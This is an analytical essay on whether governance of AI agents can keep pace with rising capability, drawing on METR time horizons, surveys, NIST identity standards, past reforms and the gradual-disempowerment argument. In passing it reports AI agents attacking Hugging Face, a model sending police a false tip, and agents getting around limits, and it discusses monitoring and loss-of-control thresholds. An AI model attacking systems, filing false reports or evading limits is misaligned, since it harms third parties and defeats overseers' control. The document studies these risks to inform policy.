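The best-known indicator of what agents can do is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for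 Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

On 20 November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Other accounts put the doubling time at about four months.

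These figures are very imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the increase was about 3.3-fold, which fits a doubling every four months. But if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the increase was eightfold, and if it was 66 hours, there was no increase.

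METR's tasks also differ from most office work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences that METR had listed for its original tasks. In those tasks, software scores the answers, no other agents are involved, and a mistake rarely has serious consequences. At the insurer, agents deal with other agents all day, and one wrong account number can lose $8,400.

Models do worse when a task requires judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports similar evidence from OpenAI's own research work. The length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time is far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply,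 and it grew much more slowly than those forecasts between June and October. Data from real work are a better guide to what agents will do in an insurer's office, but AI developers collect the data and choose what to release. Naam notes that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

Surveys of companies measure adoption more directly. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents, while nearly two-thirds had not begun to scale AI across the business. Many companies were therefore trying agents before they depended on them, when controls are easiest to add.

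The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. The products were hand-picked, so the index can't show how fast agents are spreading. Repeating the same questions in later editions could show whether developers are disclosing more.

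### Why 64 times the task length is not 64 times the risk

Suppose a standards body needs two years to write a standard and persuade companies to use it. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles six times while they wait:

2^(24/4) = 2⁶ = 64

A model that starts with tasks that take a person one working week would end with tasks that take more than a year. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would give a 100-fold rise in two years. At the threefold annual growth it gives for the years before 2024, the two-year rise would be ninefold. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

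Even if the 64-fold rise happened, it wouldn't make agents 64 times as dangerous. The insurer's expected daily loss is:

loss = actions × share that are harmful × average cost of a harmful action

If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and 0.1% of them are harmful, at an invented average cost of $500 each, the expected loss is $50,000 a day. Task length affects this figure only if it changes one of those three quantities. An agent that could manage a year-long building project would still have a token for only one payment of $8,400 on the roof claim. A better model might also misread fewer invoices. But longer tasks involve more actions between human checks, and a more capable agent may be better at getting around limits. The risk could therefore rise by much less than 64-fold, or by more than that.

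Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly to such multiplication. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heat, but AI has no scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of capability. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A small increase in a score might make a new kind of harm possible, while a large one might change almost nothing.

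The doubling is still a good reason not to base a standard on what agents can do today. A rule that exempts agents from review because they handle only ten-minute tasks could be out of date before companies adopt it. A ban on agents paying unverified accounts would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on how long a task an agent can handle.

### How well organisations govern their agents

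Two survey results suggest that many organisations are far from ready to govern agents. Koch and Wellbrock cite the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. NHIMG's *What breaks when AI adoption outpaces governance?* reports that only 44% have any policy for agents, although 92% consider governing them critical.

Both results should be treated with caution, partly because companies that sell security products benefit if the problem looks large. The Cloud Security Alliance's members include such companies. SailPoint, which sells identity software, published the 44% and 92% figures in 2025, but NHIMG attributes them to a 2026 survey, so they may be older than they appear. Each survey also covers only one point in time, so it can show that a gap exists but not whether it is closing.

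Having a policy is also a weak sign of control. An insurer could have a policy against shared logins while forty of its agents share a login. It would be more informative to ask companies how long they take to revoke an agent's credentials and what share of planted errors their staff stop.

How long it takes to notice real incidents is another useful indicator. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one. These are a few cases, all from AI developers, but a regulator could collect such dates for every reported incident and publish the median delay each year.

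The progress of standards is easier to follow, because NIST publishes its work on agent identity in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | NIST publishes a concept paper that consists largely of questions |
| 2 April 2026 | The comment period ends, and NIST receives more than 600 responses |
| August 2026 | NIST warns against shared logins and recommends existing standards |
| September 2026 | NIST and CISA finish guidance on protecting login tokens |
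| 27 October 2026 | NIST publishes ten design tenets for agent identity |
| No date announced | NIST publishes a practice guide with working examples |

The tenets came out 264 days after the concept paper. That is quick for a standards agency, but if task length doubles every four months, it would have risen about 4.5-fold in that time. NIST has yet to publish the part that a company could copy, a practice guide that Biometric Update reports will include designs and build details from NIST's own laboratory. The programme for a conference on 10 November still listed the demonstration project as "planned". Galluzzo (2026) was to present NIST's next steps there in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

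Companies do not have to wait for the guide. Booth and colleagues said in February that they would release material in stages. An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March, while NIST was still collecting comments. But guidance offers protection only when companies use it, so an assessor should count how many do.

### When control becomes hard to recover

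In 1980 the scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

The insurer could pass this point without an accident or a disobedient agent. Suppose a trained clerk needs 30 minutes for a claim and can handle 13 a day. Without its agents, the insurer would need 385 clerks for its 5,000 daily claims. If it has kept 40, they can handle 520 a day, and the backlog would grow by 4,480 a day. After two working weeks, 44,800 claims from families and businesses would be waiting. Managers who expect this will be reluctant to stop the agents for long, even if the stop button still works and they suspect a serious fault.

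The insurer can measure how much it depends on its agents by switching them off for a day each quarter and counting how many claims its staff settle. It could set a minimum, such as enough trained staff to handle all urgent claims for a month. A government could run the same exercise for hospitals, banks and welfare offices. It would accept some dependence, as people already depend on computers they couldn't replace with paper, but it should know which services could no longer run without agents.

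Other losses of control happen on a single day. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. If a company deletes its logs, no later audit can recover what they contained.

AI developers need a different threshold. Anthropic's, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe it had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim and estimated that, by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (range 1.3 to 3 times).

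The threshold lies inside that range, so METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it. A company that sets such a threshold should act when the top of the range reaches it, because waiting until the bottom reaches it could mean acting a year or more too late.

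### Two reforms that followed a failure

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a site is genuine. The intruder created hundreds of false certificates, and somebody used one to spy on Google users in Iran.

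| | Share trading | Web certificates |
|---|---|---|
| First control | Brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange | Browsers stop accepting DigiNotar's certificates |
| When it took effect | July 2011, 14 months after the crash | Within days of the discovery in August 2011 |
| Lasting record | Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders across all US exchanges | Certificate Transparency, public logs in which a site's owner can look for false certificates |
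| When the rules were written | July 2012 | June 2013 |
| When the record became widespread | Brokers began reporting in June 2020 | Chrome required logging for all new certificates from April 2018 |

In both cases, people imposed a simple control fairly quickly, while a shared record took seven to ten years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could quickly require brokers to run checks because it had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash. Governments could likewise draft rules for agents now and adopt them after an incident, when opposition is weaker.

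Companies may lack working controls even when a rule requires them. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the company more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined Knight for lacking checks that a rule already in force required.

The comparison with agents fails in several ways. Share orders and certificates are standardized and have to pass through one of a few checkpoints. An agent's payment also passes through a bank, but a misleading email from an agent to a policyholder passes through no similar checkpoint. Share orders also changed little between 2010 and 2020, so the audit trail was still useful when it arrived. A record designed for the agents of 2026 may not be. Finally, reform eventually arrived in both cases, so these cases can't show how often reform never arrives.

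The historical delays may also overstate how long a single company would need. The audit trail took so long partly because competing exchanges had to agree on its design and cost. The insurer can build its own log without its competitors' agreement.

### Reasons to expect governance in time

Much of the necessary technology already exists, including, according to NIST, narrow, short-lived credentials. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that the token guidance also covers automated services, so an insurer can apply it to agents now. The article also describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Shared logins and excessive permissions have troubled security staff for decades, even though standards exist. Companies could therefore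 build good governance in time with existing technology, but they may not do the work.

Governments also have relatively few companies to deal with. A handful of developers supply the most capable models, a few cloud companies run them, and a few networks carry most card payments. If banks and card networks refused agents without a verified identity, most shopping and claims agents would need one within months. Browser makers had this kind of power over DigiNotar. As with any identity scheme, the drawback is that a few companies could exclude agents.

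Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there is more time than the speed of invention suggests. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Some evidence on agents supports their argument. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's tests won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Koch and Wellbrock cite research by Apostolou and co-authors on industrial companies that could demonstrate advanced agents but didn't put them to work because they couldn't verify the output.

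However, electricity required new wiring, while an agent can arrive in a software update that a company has already paid for. Employees can also install agents before their managers have decided anything. Slow adoption on average does not protect the customers of a company that adopts early and carelessly. The argument is strongest for work that companies have to reorganise around agents, such as settling claims from start to finish, and weakest for assistants on employees' laptops.

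Serious incidents can speed up reform. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and three US agencies published advice on such incidents on 16 October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort to inform developers and deployers about mitigating the risks of agents. The agencies took about three months, much less time than the response to the flash crash took, but their advice is voluntary, whereas the SEC's rule was binding. Reform also depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a 20% deduction from old roofs may never be reported the way an attack on a well-known company is.

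AI might help governance keep up. Agents did much of the reading for the outside investigators at OpenAI, and they may get better and cheaper at it as models improve. If auditors gained as much from AI as developers do, auditing would speed up along with development. METR's November results show a limit, since its staff found no use for the tests that models designed. At present, AI seems more useful for searching the insurer's log for payments to new accounts than for working out which dangers the insurer has overlooked. People will have to look for those dangers, and they won't become 64 times faster at it in two years.

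### Reasons to expect it too late

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the pacing problem, a term associated with Gary Marchant's work from 2011. Legislators study a technology, negotiate a rule and give companies time to comply, while the technology keeps changing. Rohde describes a version of this problem when he argues that institutions can't keep up with agents. In his example, an investigation that ends in 2027 can't undo what an agent did in 2025.

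This objection is strong against detailed rules about models, but weaker against lasting duties such as compensating the policyholder. Investigations can't recover lost money, but they can prevent the next loss. People can take time to write limits as long as the system enforces them quickly, and software can block a payment as fast as an agent can request it.

Competition may keep those limits loose, because an insurer that ignores voluntary rules can pay claims faster than its careful rivals. A binding rule removes that advantage by holding every insurer to the same limits, although insurers may then press their government to match a more permissive country's rules.

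Open-weight models limit what any government can achieve through developers. Even if a country made the largest developers install perfect safeguards, people could still run agents on models they had already downloaded, and banks and websites would have to check those agents. But open weights also help governance, because an auditor can keep an exact copy of the model and repeat a disputed decision years later.

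Jan Kulveit and co-authors describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI does more of this work at lower cost, organisations need people less, and those that keep people in charge may fall behind.
3. People then have less power to insist on their interests, even if their formal rights remain the same.
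4. The changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that let them replace more people.

This can happen without any agent breaking a rule. The controls that catch a stolen payment would not detect it, because every credential could be valid and every audit clean. At the insurer, it might begin when the last clerk who can assess a roof retires and nobody replaces her.

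The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, including work that requires judgement, and METR's results suggest that models are still weak at such work. People could also still vote to tax or restrict AI long before it made them unnecessary. Kulveit and co-authors would reply that each step may seem too small to vote about. Today's evidence can't confirm or rule out their argument, but a government can watch for signs of the process they describe by tracking, for example, what share of its revenue comes from taxes on wages and how many public decisions its own staff could still make without AI.

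### Calls to slow frontier development

If governance can't speed up enough, developers could slow down. According to War on the Rocks, employees of leading AI companies called for this in a July 2026 letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in a September essay. They want capabilities to advance slowly enough for safety research, testing and governance to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

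A slowdown could make a large difference. If it lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, task length would rise eightfold in two years instead of 64-fold. METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen the case for a slowdown, because when AI speeds up a developer's research, the developer has less time to test each model before using it to build the next.

One objection is that the promises may have no effect. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent figures in technology, signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing powerful AI systems, but no pause followed. The essay in War on the Rocks warns of "performative restraint", in which companies say they will be careful but decide for themselves what careful means. The companies also hold most of the information that a government would need to check. The essay still grants that voluntary disclosure has some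 value, since much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from it.

Others object that a slowdown would reward whoever ignores it. If three developers or countries slow down and a fourth doesn't, the fourth may end up with the most capable model and the least interest in safety. An agreement would therefore need consequences for breaking it and outsiders who can verify what each developer is training.

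A slowdown would also do little about the agents that companies already have. The insurer's payment to account 742 didn't require a more advanced model, and neither did the shared logins, the tired reviewers or the faulty update. Companies could keep deploying today's models for years even if developers built nothing new, so a slowdown is worth more if developers and governments agree beforehand what they will finish during it. For example, they might agree that NIST will publish its practice guide, that banks will accept payments only from agents with verified authority, and that outside investigators will have a legal right to enter a developer after a serious incident.
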